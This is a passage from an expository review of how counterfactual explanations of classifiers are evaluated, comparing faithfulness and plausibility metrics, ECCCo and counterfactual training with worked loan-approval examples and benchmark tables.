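A lower score is better. The formula is the same as for the implausibility score, but with sampled inputs in place of real members of the class, so it also gives better scores to counterfactuals near the middle of a class, even when the middle is empty.

### How the practical sampler departs from the theory

In their experiments, Altmeyer and colleagues replaced ε²/2 with a fixed coefficient of 1 and gave the noise a standard deviation of 0.01, taking both values from Grathwohl and colleagues. By the formula above, a coefficient of 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41, about 140 times the value they used. Grathwohl and colleagues explain that in the correct proportion, the noise drowns out the gradient whenever the steps are large enough to be useful. They acknowledge that with their values the procedure is no longer a valid sampler.

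Samples from the practical sampler can differ greatly from the learned distribution. If a learned class is standard normal in one feature, the energy is x²/2 and the gradient is x, so each step computes x − x + 0.01r = 0.01r. The samples then have a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1, so they all sit at the densest point. In 100 dimensions, a counterfactual at the centre gets an unfaithfulness score of 0.1, while a typical draw from the learned distribution gets 10. With correct samples they would get 10 and 14.1, as with the implausibility score. The centre scores better in both cases, but the practical sampler raises the ratio between the two scores from about 1.4 to 100.

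A real network's energy has many low points, and walks that start in different places can end in different ones. The samples may therefore still vary, but their variety depends on where the walks start and how long they run. Grathwohl and colleagues trained on photographs from ten classes and found that, under one training scheme, recently started walks almost always produced frogs and long-running ones almost always produced cars.

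Altmeyer and colleagues ran 500 steps per sample. On real datasets they drew only ten samples for each counterfactual and report that using more had no substantial effect. This suggests that random error is small, but more samples from the same sampler would share its bias. On synthetic data they drew 50 samples and kept the 25 with the lowest energy, which further favours the densest regions.

Average unfaithfulness scores for five generators and two classifiers on handwritten digits all fell between 0.243 and 0.250 with structural dissimilarity as the distance, while implausibility scores for the same counterfactuals ranged from 0.289 to 0.420. Even if a difference in the third decimal place holds up across repeated runs, readers may learn little from it about how the explanations differ.

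### The same predictions from different densities

A deeper objection would apply even to a perfect sampler. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function g(x) to all of a classifier's logits leaves every prediction unchanged, because it multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by the same factor, exp g(x). But it also multiplies the implied density at x by exp g(x), which cancels only if g is constant.

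Suppose a two-class model has logits (5, 3) at A and (2, 0) at B. The class probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 at both inputs, but the density implied by the logits is about 20 times as high at A as at B. Subtracting 3 from both logits at A leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes the two implied densities equal.

Grathwohl and colleagues knew about this freedom in the logits, and their method puts it to use. For a faithfulness metric it is a serious problem, because it can reverse the ranking of two counterfactuals. Here are two versions of the income-only model, with income x in thousands of pounds:

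- **Straight-line logits:** the approval logit is 0.2x − 9 and the refusal logit is 0.
- **Curved logits:** the approval logit is −(x − 55)²/200 and the refusal logit is −(x − 35)²/200.

The difference between the two logits is 0.2x − 9 in both versions, so each applicant has the same probability of approval under both, and both approve anyone who earns more than £45,000. The curved version implies the normal distribution of repayers' incomes around £55,000. In the straight-line version, every extra £1,000 of income multiplies the density by 1.22, without limit. The density therefore has an infinite total, and the learned distribution does not exist unless income has a maximum. If the maximum is £200,000, repayers' average income under the learned distribution is £195,000.

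| Counterfactual income | Unfaithfulness, straight-line logits | Unfaithfulness, curved logits |
|---|---|---|
| £55,000 | £140,000 | £8,000 |
| £190,000 | £6,400 | £135,000 |

Even these figures assume correct samples and depend on a convention for assigning logits. Many two-class models, including logistic regression, produce one score s instead of two logits. The straight-line version treats s as the approval logit and sets the refusal logit to 0. We could equally set the approval logit to 0 and the refusal logit to −s, which gives the same probabilities but makes every possible applicant equally typical of the people who repay.

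Predicted probabilities alone therefore do not determine the learned distribution. They do determine the difference between two logits, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Up to a constant, this difference measures how much more typical an input is of one class than of the other. A score that used only this difference would avoid the objection, but it would measure only the model's confidence in the target class. That is a stricter kind of validity, and validity is too weak to measure faithfulness.

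### Does training settle the matter?

A trained network's logits are determined by its parameters, and its owner can read them. The learned distribution is therefore defined, even though another network could give the same predictions with different logits. However, this does not show that the distribution has anything to do with the network's decisions.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified VGG19, a standard image classifier. They summed the activity of the units at the upper-left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by ten, and added the result to every logit. This did not change any predicted probability. They then ran Grad-CAM, a method that marks the parts of an image that most affect a chosen output. When they applied it to the logits, it highlighted the upper-left corner, whether the image showed a football,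 a maze or a dog. When they applied it to the probabilities, the modification did not change the heatmaps.

Further training would not remove the alteration, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and no error signal reaches the added connection. Lerma and Lucas studied heatmaps rather than counterfactuals, but their alteration would also change the implied density. Langevin sampling would then drift towards images that excite the upper-left corner.

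Few developers would tamper with their networks in this way, so it matters what ordinary training does. Srinivas and Fleuret found mixed evidence. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and found that it implied higher densities for photographs with added noise than for the originals. They also trained versions with a penalty that pulled the implied density towards the data or pushed it away, and a version with a penalty on large gradients. For each version, they generated images from random inputs by raising the logit of a class, then tested whether a separately trained classifier recognised the intended class.

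| Training | Accuracy on real photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Density pushed away from the data | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Density pulled towards the data | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

Guessing would succeed 1 per cent of the time, so the standard network's logits carry some information about what each class looks like. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the usual training algorithm may discourage large gradients, but they leave this open. The table also shows that accuracy only weakly constrains the density, since the second and fourth networks differ by less than two points in accuracy but by more than 60 in the recognisability of their images. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that logit-based tools describe the implied density, "not the underlying discriminative model which we wish to interpret".

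Joint energy training, which Grathwohl and colleagues introduced, gives developers a way to make the logits mean something. It splits the joint log density into two parts and trains on both:

log pθ(x, y) = log pθ(y|x) + log pθ(x)

The first part is the ordinary classification objective, which does not depend on g(x). The second part does, because it improves when the energy of real inputs falls relative to that of inputs sampled from the model. If training succeeded completely, it would determine the logits up to a constant, and the implied density would be the true one.

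Joint training succeeds only in part. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the jointly trained network classified 92.9 per cent correctly, against 93.6 per cent for the same architecture with conventional training. This is a small loss of accuracy, but the training runs regularly diverged and had to start again with other settings. The density that the network assigned to images was only moderately sensible. A random CIFAR-10 photograph had a higher density than a random picture of a house number 67 per cent of the time, and a higher density than a blank image only 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The 100 images with the highest density among those the network generated were all cars.

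*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer et al.) uses a related idea, a penalty that compares the energy of real members of the target class with the energy of counterfactuals. This penalty, too, makes training favor some values of g(x) over others.

The unfaithfulness score has its clearest meaning for models trained in one of these ways. That does not help a lender who must explain decisions a conventional model has already made. The lender could train a new model jointly, but its explanations would describe a model that did not make those decisions.

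### Which models the score can cover

Altmeyer and colleagues note that their score cannot evaluate models such as decision trees, because Langevin sampling needs gradients. This excludes much of the practical use of counterfactuals, since tree-based models often do well on tabular data. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) tried several classifiers on datasets about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, predicted best.

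A tree's output is constant between its splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the sampler no direction. Other sampling methods, such as the Metropolis algorithm, need only the energy at each point and would work on trees, but they would not resolve the objection about logits. Binary features are a problem even in a neural network, because Langevin sampling moves continuously and can produce values between the two allowed ones, such as 0.6 for whether an applicant lives in a favoured postcode.

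The scores also depend on the choice of distance. Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledged this, chose their distances case by case, and hoped later work would define universal metrics. Their 2026 paper keeps the energy-based interpretation of faithfulness, but its main results measure only plausibility and cost. It uses maximum mean discrepancy only for plausibility, although the same calculation with sampled inputs instead of real ones would detect counterfactuals that cluster in an empty centre.

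The comparison between generators also somewhat favors ECCCo, the generator that Altmeyer and colleagues introduced together with the score. ECCCo searches for low-energy counterfactuals, and the score measures distance to low-energy samples. The two calculations differ, so ECCCo was not guaranteed to score well, but it had a better chance than methods with other objectives.

### Deleting the features that changed

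Other metrics look at which features an explanation singles out and test whether the model depends on them. They use predicted probabilities, so shifting the logits does not affect them, and they work on any model that answers queries. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two such scores in 2020 for explanations that pick out the important words in a text. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write them as

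sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

where R is the set of selected words and s is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text. If the selected words are enough to support the prediction, the probability barely falls when the others disappear, so low sufficiency is good. If the prediction needs the selected words, the probability falls a long way without them, so high comprehensiveness is good.

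Yücel suggests using both scores for counterfactuals, but reports no results for them. The obvious way to apply them is to let R be the features that the counterfactual changes. Unlike a word in a text, however, the income field in a loan application can't be deleted, so someone has to choose a replacement value.

The value used to replace a deleted feature can decide the result. Suppose a lender awards one point per £1,000 of income and 20 for a favoured postcode, and refuses an applicant with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.2 × (points − 50))). An applicant with an income of £35,000 and no favoured postcode has 35 points and a 95 per cent probability of refusal. One counterfactual raises her income to £50,000 and another moves her to a favoured postcode. We could replace a deleted feature's points with the average among all applicants (50 for income and 8 for postcode) or among people who only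 just passed (35 for income and 16 for postcode).

| Replacement values | Score | Income counterfactual | Postcode counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| All applicants | Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Just passed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Just passed | Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.00 |

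The income counterfactual is more faithful on both scores with the first set of values, and the postcode counterfactual is more faithful on both with the second. The two sets are the same comparison groups that gave conflicting principal reasons under the US credit rule, so the metric reproduces that disagreement.

A counterfactual supplies its own replacement values. If we use those, "x without R" becomes x′, and comprehensiveness becomes the fall in the probability of refusal between the applicant and her counterfactual. The fall is 0.45 for income and 0.68 for postcode, but postcode scores higher only because its counterfactual goes further past the threshold. Any counterfactual that passes the threshold by a wide margin would score well, so the metric is again measuring confidence.

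Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two scores can also contradict each other. Duplicated information is enough to cause this. Suppose an applicant's file records one unpaid debt twice, as a missed payment and as a collection notice, and either entry has the same effect as both. Her probability of refusal is 0.9 on the full file, 0.6 on the debt entries alone and 0.3 on her low income alone. The missed payment has the better sufficiency score, where lower is better, at 0.3 against 0.6 for income. But income has the better comprehensiveness score, at 0.3 against 0 for the missed payment, because deleting the missed payment leaves the collection notice in the file and the prediction unchanged.

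Shanklin and colleagues interpret scores such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness as tests of whether the model behaves as the explanation implies. They analyse only explanations that rank or select features, and say that a similar analysis may extend to counterfactuals. But a list of important words implies that the prediction depends on those words, whereas a counterfactual implies only that certain new values would change the output, which can be true of features that contributed little to the original decision. Low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness would be good evidence that the original prediction depended on the changed features, which the counterfactual does not imply.

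### Comparing a counterfactual with SHAP

Liedeker and colleagues use a score called completeness, which measures how many of the important features a counterfactual changes. They take the importance of each feature from SHAP, a popular method that divides the gap between one prediction and an average prediction among the features. If φᵢ is the share of feature i, then

completeness = Σ |φᵢ| over changed features in the top k ÷ Σ |φᵢ| over all the top k

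where the top k are the features with the largest shares in absolute value. They used k = 5. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it works on tree models such as the ones they studied.

Completeness tests a counterfactual against a SHAP explanation, whose own faithfulness is in doubt. SHAP also needs a comparison group, and the same two groups again give different results. In a points system, a feature's share is the difference between the applicant's points for that feature and the group's average. Measured against all applicants, the income counterfactual has a completeness of 15/(15 + 8) ≈ 0.65 and the postcode counterfactual 0.35. Measured against people who only just passed, the scores are 0 and 1. Bordt and colleagues argue that there is no unique way to divide a decision among its features, and their argument applies to SHAP as well.

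Completeness also doesn't depend on the size or direction of the changes, so a counterfactual that changes every important feature gets a perfect score. "Had you lived in a favoured postcode and earned £1,000 less" is valid, since it comes to 54 points, and its completeness is 1 for either comparison group. Yet it is absurd advice and suggests that the lender counts income against people. The metric also penalises counterfactuals that change few features, although most researchers prefer them.

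A low score can still give an auditor a reason to investigate. If a counterfactual changes none of the features that SHAP ranks highly, either the two methods measure different things or one of them is wrong about the model, and the auditor could query the model to find out which.

### Whether the change carries over to another model

Image researchers worry about a different kind of unfaithfulness. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that a counterfactual can exploit a small local irregularity that does not represent the classifier's general behavior, even when the altered image is realistic. They also argue that a poor-quality image that reveals the features a classifier uses is more useful than a beautiful one that does not.

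*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) turns this concern into three conditions. A faithful counterfactual has to be a realistic image, the realistic images close to it have to belong to the new class as well, and the change has to point in the direction w in which the classifier's decision mainly varies:

|cos(x − x′, w)| ≈ 1

The third condition comes closest of the three to measuring what the model relies on, but for tabular data the result depends on the units. With income in units of £10,000, the lender's boundary has the direction (10, 20), so the cosine is 0.45 for a change in income and 0.89 for a change in postcode. If the unit is £100,000 instead, the direction becomes (100, 20) and the cosines become 0.98 and 0.20.

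Nobody can check the conditions directly for images, because that would require writing down the set of realistic images. The paper instead trains a second model and counts how many of the counterfactuals also change that model's prediction. This simpler test is meant to filter out changes that work only because of quirks in the first model's weights. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) applies the same test to counterfactuals for graphs (networks of linked nodes).

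Hvilshøj and colleagues use almost the same calculation, which they call the oracle score, to detect unrealistic counterfactuals. Nearly the same number is therefore used as evidence of plausibility in some papers and of faithfulness in others. The main difference is the second model's training data. An oracle trained on true labels shows whether a change makes sense in the world. A copy trained on the first model's outputs, called a distilled model, is arguably better evidence of what the first model does, because it may also reproduce that model's mistakes.

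Even a distilled copy reproduces only some of the original model's mistakes. If a credit model approves a few applicants because of a fault in its weights, and the copy does not, a counterfactual that exposes the fault will fail the test. An engineer studying the model's general behaviour may be glad to filter out that counterfactual, but an applicant the model has refused needs to know about it, because the decision was made by the model and not the copy.

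## When plausibility and faithfulness come apart

Altmeyer and colleagues' definitions of plausibility and faithfulness differ only in the distribution they use, so the two properties coincide if a model has learned the real distribution perfectly. Otherwise a valid counterfactual can have one without the other.

The 22-year-old has one year of employment, and the lender approves anyone with at least five. Suppose the model has learned that repayers of any age usually have between seven and 23 years of employment, without learning that age limits how long a person can have worked. The real repayers include many young people with about five years of employment.

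| Counterfactual | Plausible? | Faithful to the learned distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 36, 15 years employed | Yes | Yes |
| Aged 22, 5 years employed | Yes | No |
| Aged 22, 15 years employed | No | Yes |
| Aged 22, 40 years employed | No | No |

The 22-year-old with 15 years of employment cannot exist, but an engineer would want to see the record because it exposes the model's mistake. The 22-year-old with five years of employment is an ordinary borrower, and nothing in that record suggests a fault in the model.

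### Adversarial examples

Researchers often cite adversarial examples as the typical counterfactual that is faithful to the model but implausible. Searching for one is almost the same as searching for a counterfactual. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes both searches as one optimisation problem that balances closeness to the original input against closeness to the desired output. Wachter and colleagues had already called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Semantics and explanation* (2020), Browne and Swift go further and treat the two as formally equivalent. They think the difference lies in what the features mean to people, so a change in salary makes sense as an explanation but a change in 300 pixel values does not.

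Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two searches give the same answer. They assume that the model's score is locally linear, f(x) = w·x + b, and compare Wachter and colleagues' method with DeepFool, an attack that takes the shortest step to the decision boundary. With squared Euclidean distance, the changes are

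counterfactual search: (s − f(x)) · w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

DeepFool: −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

where s is the score that the counterfactual should reach. If s is 0, the score at the boundary, the two changes become identical as λ shrinks to zero. (The paper prints a non-zero λ for exact equality, but that value does not satisfy its own formula.) For the lender that adds up points for income and postcode, both methods would move the applicant to the nearest point on the boundary, with its impossible fractional postcode.

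Restricting the search to realistic data does not remove the overlap between counterfactuals and adversarial examples. C-CHVAE, the 2019 method for generating "faithful counterfactuals", compresses an input into a code and looks for the smallest change to the code that changes how the decoded result is classified. Zhao and colleagues' attack, which produces "natural" adversarial examples, does the same. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same objective if they use the same generative model and can change any feature. In their experiments, the outputs of these two methods were more alike than those of the other methods they compared.

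Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples still differ, because only adversarial examples have to be misclassified. An image classifier that is always right would have no adversarial examples, but we could still generate counterfactuals for it, such as a 9 that resembles the original 3. In Freiesleben's loan example, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The false claim changes the model's decision but not her ability to repay.

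Misclassification is closely related to implausibility, because the formal definition of plausibility compares a counterfactual with the true members of the target class. An image that still looks like a 9 may be realistic, but not as a 7. Freiesleben explains that searches on images often end this way because real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and the classes lie far apart within it. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to fall in a region that the model's training data barely covers. Tabular data have fewer features with simpler relations between them, and generators for such data usually change only a few features, which leaves more of those relations intact.

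Whether an adversarial example is faithful depends on the definition. Every successful attack is faithful if faithfulness only means validity, but many are not if it means fitting the distribution the model has learned. That distribution assigns higher probability to inputs with a very high target-class logit, and for a poorly trained model those inputs may look like noise.

### Realistic explanations of a fragile model

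A counterfactual can also be plausible but unfaithful. This happens when a generator such as REVISE uses a second model to make its output realistic, and the classifier only has to assign that output to the target class. If an almost invisible change to an image of a 9 makes a classifier label it a 7, the classifier will usually label a well-formed 7 as a 7 too. The user sees only the well-formed 7, which doesn't show how fragile the classifier is.

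In the doctoral dissertation *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, Altmeyer (2026) says that using a surrogate to generate counterfactuals can "whitewash" an untrustworthy model, because people may credit the classifier with what the surrogate has learned about realistic data. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) raises a similar concern about medical scans. When a generative model draws the counterfactual, it can be hard to tell whether an image feature comes from the classifier's decision boundary, the generative model or a quirk of the search. The paper's method avoids generative models and builds counterfactuals from the image regions that the classifier relies on.

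### The case for putting plausibility first

The best argument for plausibility is that people act on the advice. A rejected loan applicant wants a record that she can reach and that the model will approve. The model will approve any valid counterfactual, even an unfaithful one. If the counterfactual also describes the kind of borrower who repays, she gets the loan and can probably afford it. She loses little if the model has learned a different picture of the typical borrower. Realistic advice may also last longer, since Altmeyer and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Artelt and colleagues that plausible counterfactuals tend to be more robust.

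Some of the best evidence for this position comes from Altmeyer, who argues for the other side. In one chapter, simulated applicants follow their counterfactuals, the lender retrains its model on the results, and the cycle repeats. When the advice was to make the smallest possible change, the models got worse over time. A bank that gave such advice could expect more credit risk, because it would approve people who had only just crossed the decision boundary. Generators designed for plausibility did less damage than Wachter and colleagues' method. The simplest remedy was to continue each search until the model assigned approval a high probability. The simulations are close to a worst case, since everyone follows the advice exactly and no new applicants arrive, but they show that unrealistic advice can harm people other than the person who receives it.

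*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that adversarial images often satisfy both validity and proximity, so a generator optimized only for these two criteria may return an image that looks unchanged to a person.

Some definitions require plausibility. *CounterFlow* (2026) requires a counterfactual to have a density in the target class above a fixed threshold. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* counts a counterfactual as faithful only if it is a realistic image, so by its definition a counterfactual cannot be faithful but implausible. Freiesleben instead requires a counterfactual to be the closest input with a different output. A more distant input might change an applicant's sex as well as her salary, and she would wrongly conclude that her sex had counted against her. By this standard, many plausible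 counterfactuals do not qualify as counterfactuals, although Freiesleben accepts that they may still be useful explanations. These definitions reflect what each researcher wants from an explanation, so they cannot settle which property should take priority.

### The case for putting faithfulness first

The third proposition accompanying Altmeyer's dissertation is that "inducing plausibility at all costs is a misguided paradigm for explainable AI." The argument is about accountability. Models make decisions that affect people, and explanations only describe those decisions. If developers adjust the explanations until they look sensible, a model can keep making decisions for bad reasons without anyone noticing. Altmeyer therefore recommends that explanations be faithful first and plausible second, and that developers improve the model when a faithful explanation looks absurd.

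This is most convincing for audits. An auditor wants to find a model's faults, and a method that can produce only realistic inputs cannot show how the model treats unrealistic ones. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* argues that the most informative counterfactual for an audit is an image close to the original that the classifier assigns to the target class, which is not necessarily the most realistic image. This criterion is faithfulness in the sense of validity, and it would admit many adversarial examples that the learned-distribution definition excludes.

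Altmeyer finds it very difficult to imagine a situation that calls for plausible but unfaithful advice, and would accept such advice only as a short-term solution. How the model works matters even to the rejected applicant, who can use a realistic and valid target whatever else the model has learned. If the model is fragile, it may approve the exact record in her explanation but refuse one that differs by a few pounds, and few people can match a target exactly.

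The whitewashing argument shows that a realistic explanation is not evidence of a good model, but it does not follow that an applicant should receive unrealistic advice because her lender's model is bad.

### How ECCCo works

ECCCo, short for Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals, is an attempt by Altmeyer and colleagues to put faithfulness first without giving up plausibility. It looks for the x′ that minimises

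loss(M(x′), y+) + λ₁ · d(x, x′) + λ₂ · E(x′|y+) + λ₃ · Ω(x′)

The first two terms are the prediction loss and the distance penalty from Wachter and colleagues' method.

ECCCo pursues faithfulness by minimising the energy, E(x′|y+), which is the negative target-class logit. This moves x′ towards inputs that the model scores as strongly typical of the class. The search needs only the logit and its gradient, so it does not have to draw samples from the learned distribution. But models that make the same decisions can have different logits, and the energy term then differs too. For the income-only lender with curved logits, the term would pull a counterfactual towards an income of £55,000. With straight-line logits that give every applicant the same decision as the curved ones, the energy would keep falling as income rose, and only the distance penalty would hold the counterfactual back.

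The last term, Ω, penalises uncertainty, measured by conformal prediction. Suppose the lender sets aside some past cases, computes 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome of each, and finds that 90 per cent of the results are 0.6 or less. For a new record, the lender lists every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.4. The list will contain the true outcome about 90 per cent of the time. A record with a 55 per cent chance of approval has both outcomes on its list, while one with a 95 per cent chance has only approval. Ω is a smooth version of the list's length, so that a gradient search can reduce it.

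A variant called ECCCo+ uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the training data vary, then searches along those directions. This is a milder intervention than REVISE's generative model, but like that model, it adds information that does not come from the classifier.

### What the benchmark found

The 2024 paper compared ECCCo with other generators on eight datasets. For each tabular dataset, Altmeyer and colleagues repeated the test 50 times with 100 randomly chosen inputs for every combination of model and generator, which produced about 1.5 million counterfactuals. They ran every search until it had almost stopped moving, instead of ending it at the decision boundary, so that differences in the results would reflect the generators' objectives.

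The results for California Housing, a dataset of house prices, show the conflict. One model was an ordinary ensemble, which averages several conventionally trained networks. The other was an ensemble of networks trained with joint energy training, which also teaches a network what its inputs look like. Lower scores are better.

| Generator | Ordinary ensemble: unfaithfulness | Ordinary ensemble: implausibility | Joint energy ensemble: unfaithfulness | Joint energy ensemble: implausibility |
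|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Schut | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

ECCCo had the best unfaithfulness score and the worst implausibility score for the ordinary ensemble, but it improved on Wachter on both measures for the joint energy ensemble.

REVISE's implausibility scores are the best support for the whitewashing argument. They were 0.58 and 0.59 for the two models, so its counterfactuals looked about equally realistic for both. Someone who saw only REVISE's output would have no reason to suspect that the models differed. ECCCo's implausibility, by contrast, was 1.94 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.69 for the other. This comparison does not depend on the unfaithfulness score, because implausibility measures distance to real data.

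The gain in faithfulness is less impressive. For the ordinary ensemble, ECCCo's unfaithfulness was 9 per cent lower than Wachter's, while its implausibility was 72 per cent higher. Even ECCCo's counterfactuals were on average 3.69 units from the model's samples, about twice as far as from real members of the class. For the joint energy ensemble, REVISE matched ECCCo on unfaithfulness and produced slightly more plausible counterfactuals, although it does not use the classifier's energy.

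Altmeyer's dissertation acknowledges that ECCCo is biased towards the unfaithfulness score by construction, but notes that the same is true of any method that targets a particular score. That is fair, but the bias makes ECCCo's first place on unfaithfulness weak evidence that people would learn more about the model from its explanations. An earlier version penalised the unfaithfulness score directly. The team dropped that version because it needed much more computation and had difficulty producing plausible explanations.

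Without the energy term, ECCCo's scores for the ordinary ensemble were 4.03 and 1.12, almost the same as Wachter's. Without the uncertainty term, they were 3.70 and 1.94, almost the same as the full method's. The paper concludes that reducing uncertainty plays an important role in faithfulness, but on this dataset the energy term produced nearly all of the improvement in faithfulness and also caused the loss of plausibility.

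The energy term can also be too strong, and Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots unless they restrain it. This may have happened on a simple artificial dataset with two well-separated classes, where an ordinary network was 99 per cent accurate. ECCCo's unfaithfulness was 0.17 against Wachter's 0.46, but its implausibility was 0.31 against 0.07, and its counterfactuals were more than twice as far from the original inputs as Wachter's. The network may have learned a poor picture of the data, which ECCCo's counterfactuals reflected. Alternatively, the logits of a conventionally trained network may mean little away from the data, and optimising against them may have moved the counterfactuals there. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

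The results for handwritten digits are harder to interpret, partly because the unfaithfulness scores were almost identical and partly because the implausibility scores did not match how the example images looked. Schut's example 7 had looked adversarial and REVISE's realistic, but for the simpler classifier Schut scored 0.303 on implausibility and REVISE 0.301, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. For the other classifier, a convolutional network called LeNet-5, Schut had the best implausibility score of any generator, at 0.289. Because the implausibility score cannot separate these two generators, it is a poor basis for estimating how much plausibility a faithful method loses on images.

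### Changing the model instead

If a faithful explanation is implausible because the model has learned something unrealistic, developers can try to improve the model. The table for California Housing suggests that this could help resolve the dispute. Joint energy training cut ECCCo's implausibility by nearly two-thirds, and the ensemble's accuracy fell only from 88 to 86 per cent. A Delft study, *How Does Predictive Uncertainty Quantification Correlate with the Plausibility of Counterfactual Explanations*, also found that models with built-in uncertainty estimates tended to give more plausible counterfactuals on image data.

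In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer and colleagues do this by generating counterfactuals while the model is still learning. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick some training inputs, and for each one a random target class and a real member x⁺ of that class.
2. Search for a counterfactual x′ of each input by gradient descent, and keep it if the model gives the target class a high enough probability.
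3. Save an intermediate point from the same search, one at which no feature has changed by more than a small amount, as an adversarial example.
4. Update the model's parameters to reduce the sum of four terms.

The terms are the ordinary classification loss, an energy comparison, a loss on the adversarial examples, and a penalty that stops the energies from growing without limit. The energy comparison is

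E(x⁺|y+) − E(x′|y+)

Reducing this loss makes the model treat real members of the class as more typical and the current counterfactuals as less typical. If the counterfactuals are unrealistic, the model learns to stop favouring inputs like them. As they come to resemble real members, the two energies balance and this effect weakens. The adversarial loss trains the model to keep its original classification when an input has barely changed. The paper identifies adversarial examples by the size of the change, whereas Freiesleben identifies them by misclassification.

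The researchers tested the method on nine datasets, four of them artificial. The baseline was a conventionally trained network, which they describe as deliberately weak so that any improvement would be due to the new training. They used ECCCo without its uncertainty term to generate the counterfactuals. The table shows changes from the baseline, and negative numbers in the first three columns are improvements. "Unclear" marks results whose 99 per cent confidence interval includes zero.

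| Dataset | Implausibility (average distance) | Implausibility (maximum mean discrepancy) | Cost with protected features | Valid counterfactuals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | −26% | −51% | −16% | 100%, 100% |
| Circles | −59% | −94% | −43% | 51%, 100% |
| Moons | −20% | −8% (unclear) | −5% | 100%, 100% |
| Overlapping clusters | +2% (unclear) | +28% (unclear) | −41% | 98%, 86% |
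| Adult (census) | 0% (unclear) | −34% | −4% (unclear) | 99%, 68% |
| California Housing | −11% | −63% | −44% | 100%, 100% |
| Credit-card default | −10% | −50% | +18% | 100%, 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −25% | −66% | 100%, 94% |
| MNIST (digits) | −6% | +70% (unclear) | +35% | 100%, 100% |
| Average | −15.6% | −25.3% | −18.5% | 94%, 91% |

Both averages depend heavily on which datasets are included. On the five real datasets alone, average distance fell by 7.6 per cent, about half the headline figure, because the largest gains came from artificial data. The average reduction in maximum mean discrepancy, by contrast, would be larger, at 37 per cent, without the very noisy digits result.

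The two scores give different results on Adult and MNIST. On Adult, average distance did not change, while the discrepancy fell by a third. According to the paper, Adult's many categorical features may have made it hard to generate valid counterfactuals during training. This could explain a lack of improvement, but not why only one score improved. The counterfactuals may have become more varied without moving closer to the average member of the class. On MNIST, average distance improved slightly, but the discrepancy was too noisy to confirm or contradict that improvement. The paper's example images support it, since the counterfactuals look like digits only after the new training.

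Cost is the distance from the original input to a counterfactual that only just succeeds, with features such as age held fixed. It fell on average but rose by 18 per cent for credit-card default and by 35 per cent for the digits. Altmeyer and colleagues think that in these two cases greater plausibility probably raised the cost by more than protecting features lowered it. For digits, the baseline network had many adversarial counterfactuals close to the original inputs, and the training removed them. They accept that "plausibility is costly" in general. An engineer may be glad to lose a short route to loan approval that had nothing to do with repayment, even though a rejected applicant then has to make larger changes to be approved.

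Some applicants would get no counterfactual. The share of searches that reached the target class fell from 99 to 68 per cent on Adult and from 100 to 72 per cent for credit-card default. The paper says that longer searches could raise these figures. But its plausibility scores cover only valid counterfactuals, so on these two datasets the comparison leaves out more than a quarter of the retrained model's searches. If the failed searches were the harder cases, leaving them out accounts for part of the improvement.

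The training had a clearer effect on robustness to attacks. On deliberately altered inputs, the baseline's accuracy sometimes dropped almost to zero, while the retrained models held up well. Accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changed, except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. When the researchers used REVISE instead of ECCCo to generate counterfactuals during training, the gains in plausibility were usually smaller, and implausibility was more likely to rise. They take this as a sign that a model learns more from faithful explanations than from ones that depend on a surrogate. This is a good practical argument for faithfulness, although the main results also used ECCCo to produce the test counterfactuals, which may favor models trained on ECCCo's output.

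Counterfactual training changes a model's decisions as well as its explanations. The researchers protected age in all four real tabular datasets, which should make a model rely on it less. On the credit-card default dataset, the measured sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero. On Give Me Some Credit, it rose from 0.16 to 0.71, possibly because the data violated the method's assumptions or because the sensitivity measure did not suit the dataset.

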